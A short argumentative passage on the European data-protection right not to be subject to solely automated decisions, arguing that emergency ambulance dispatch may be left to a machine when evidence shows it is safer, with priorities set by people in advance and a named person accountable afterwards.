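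European data protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that seriously affects them. The exceptions include decisions that another law authorises, as long as that law protects people's rights and interests. This works well for a loan, because the bank can have someone reconsider it next week, but an ambulance can't wait for an appeal. If strong evidence shows that the machine is safer for both callers, it should choose in the moment. People should set its priorities in advance, and a named person should have the duty to explain afterwards why the ambulance went to someone else.
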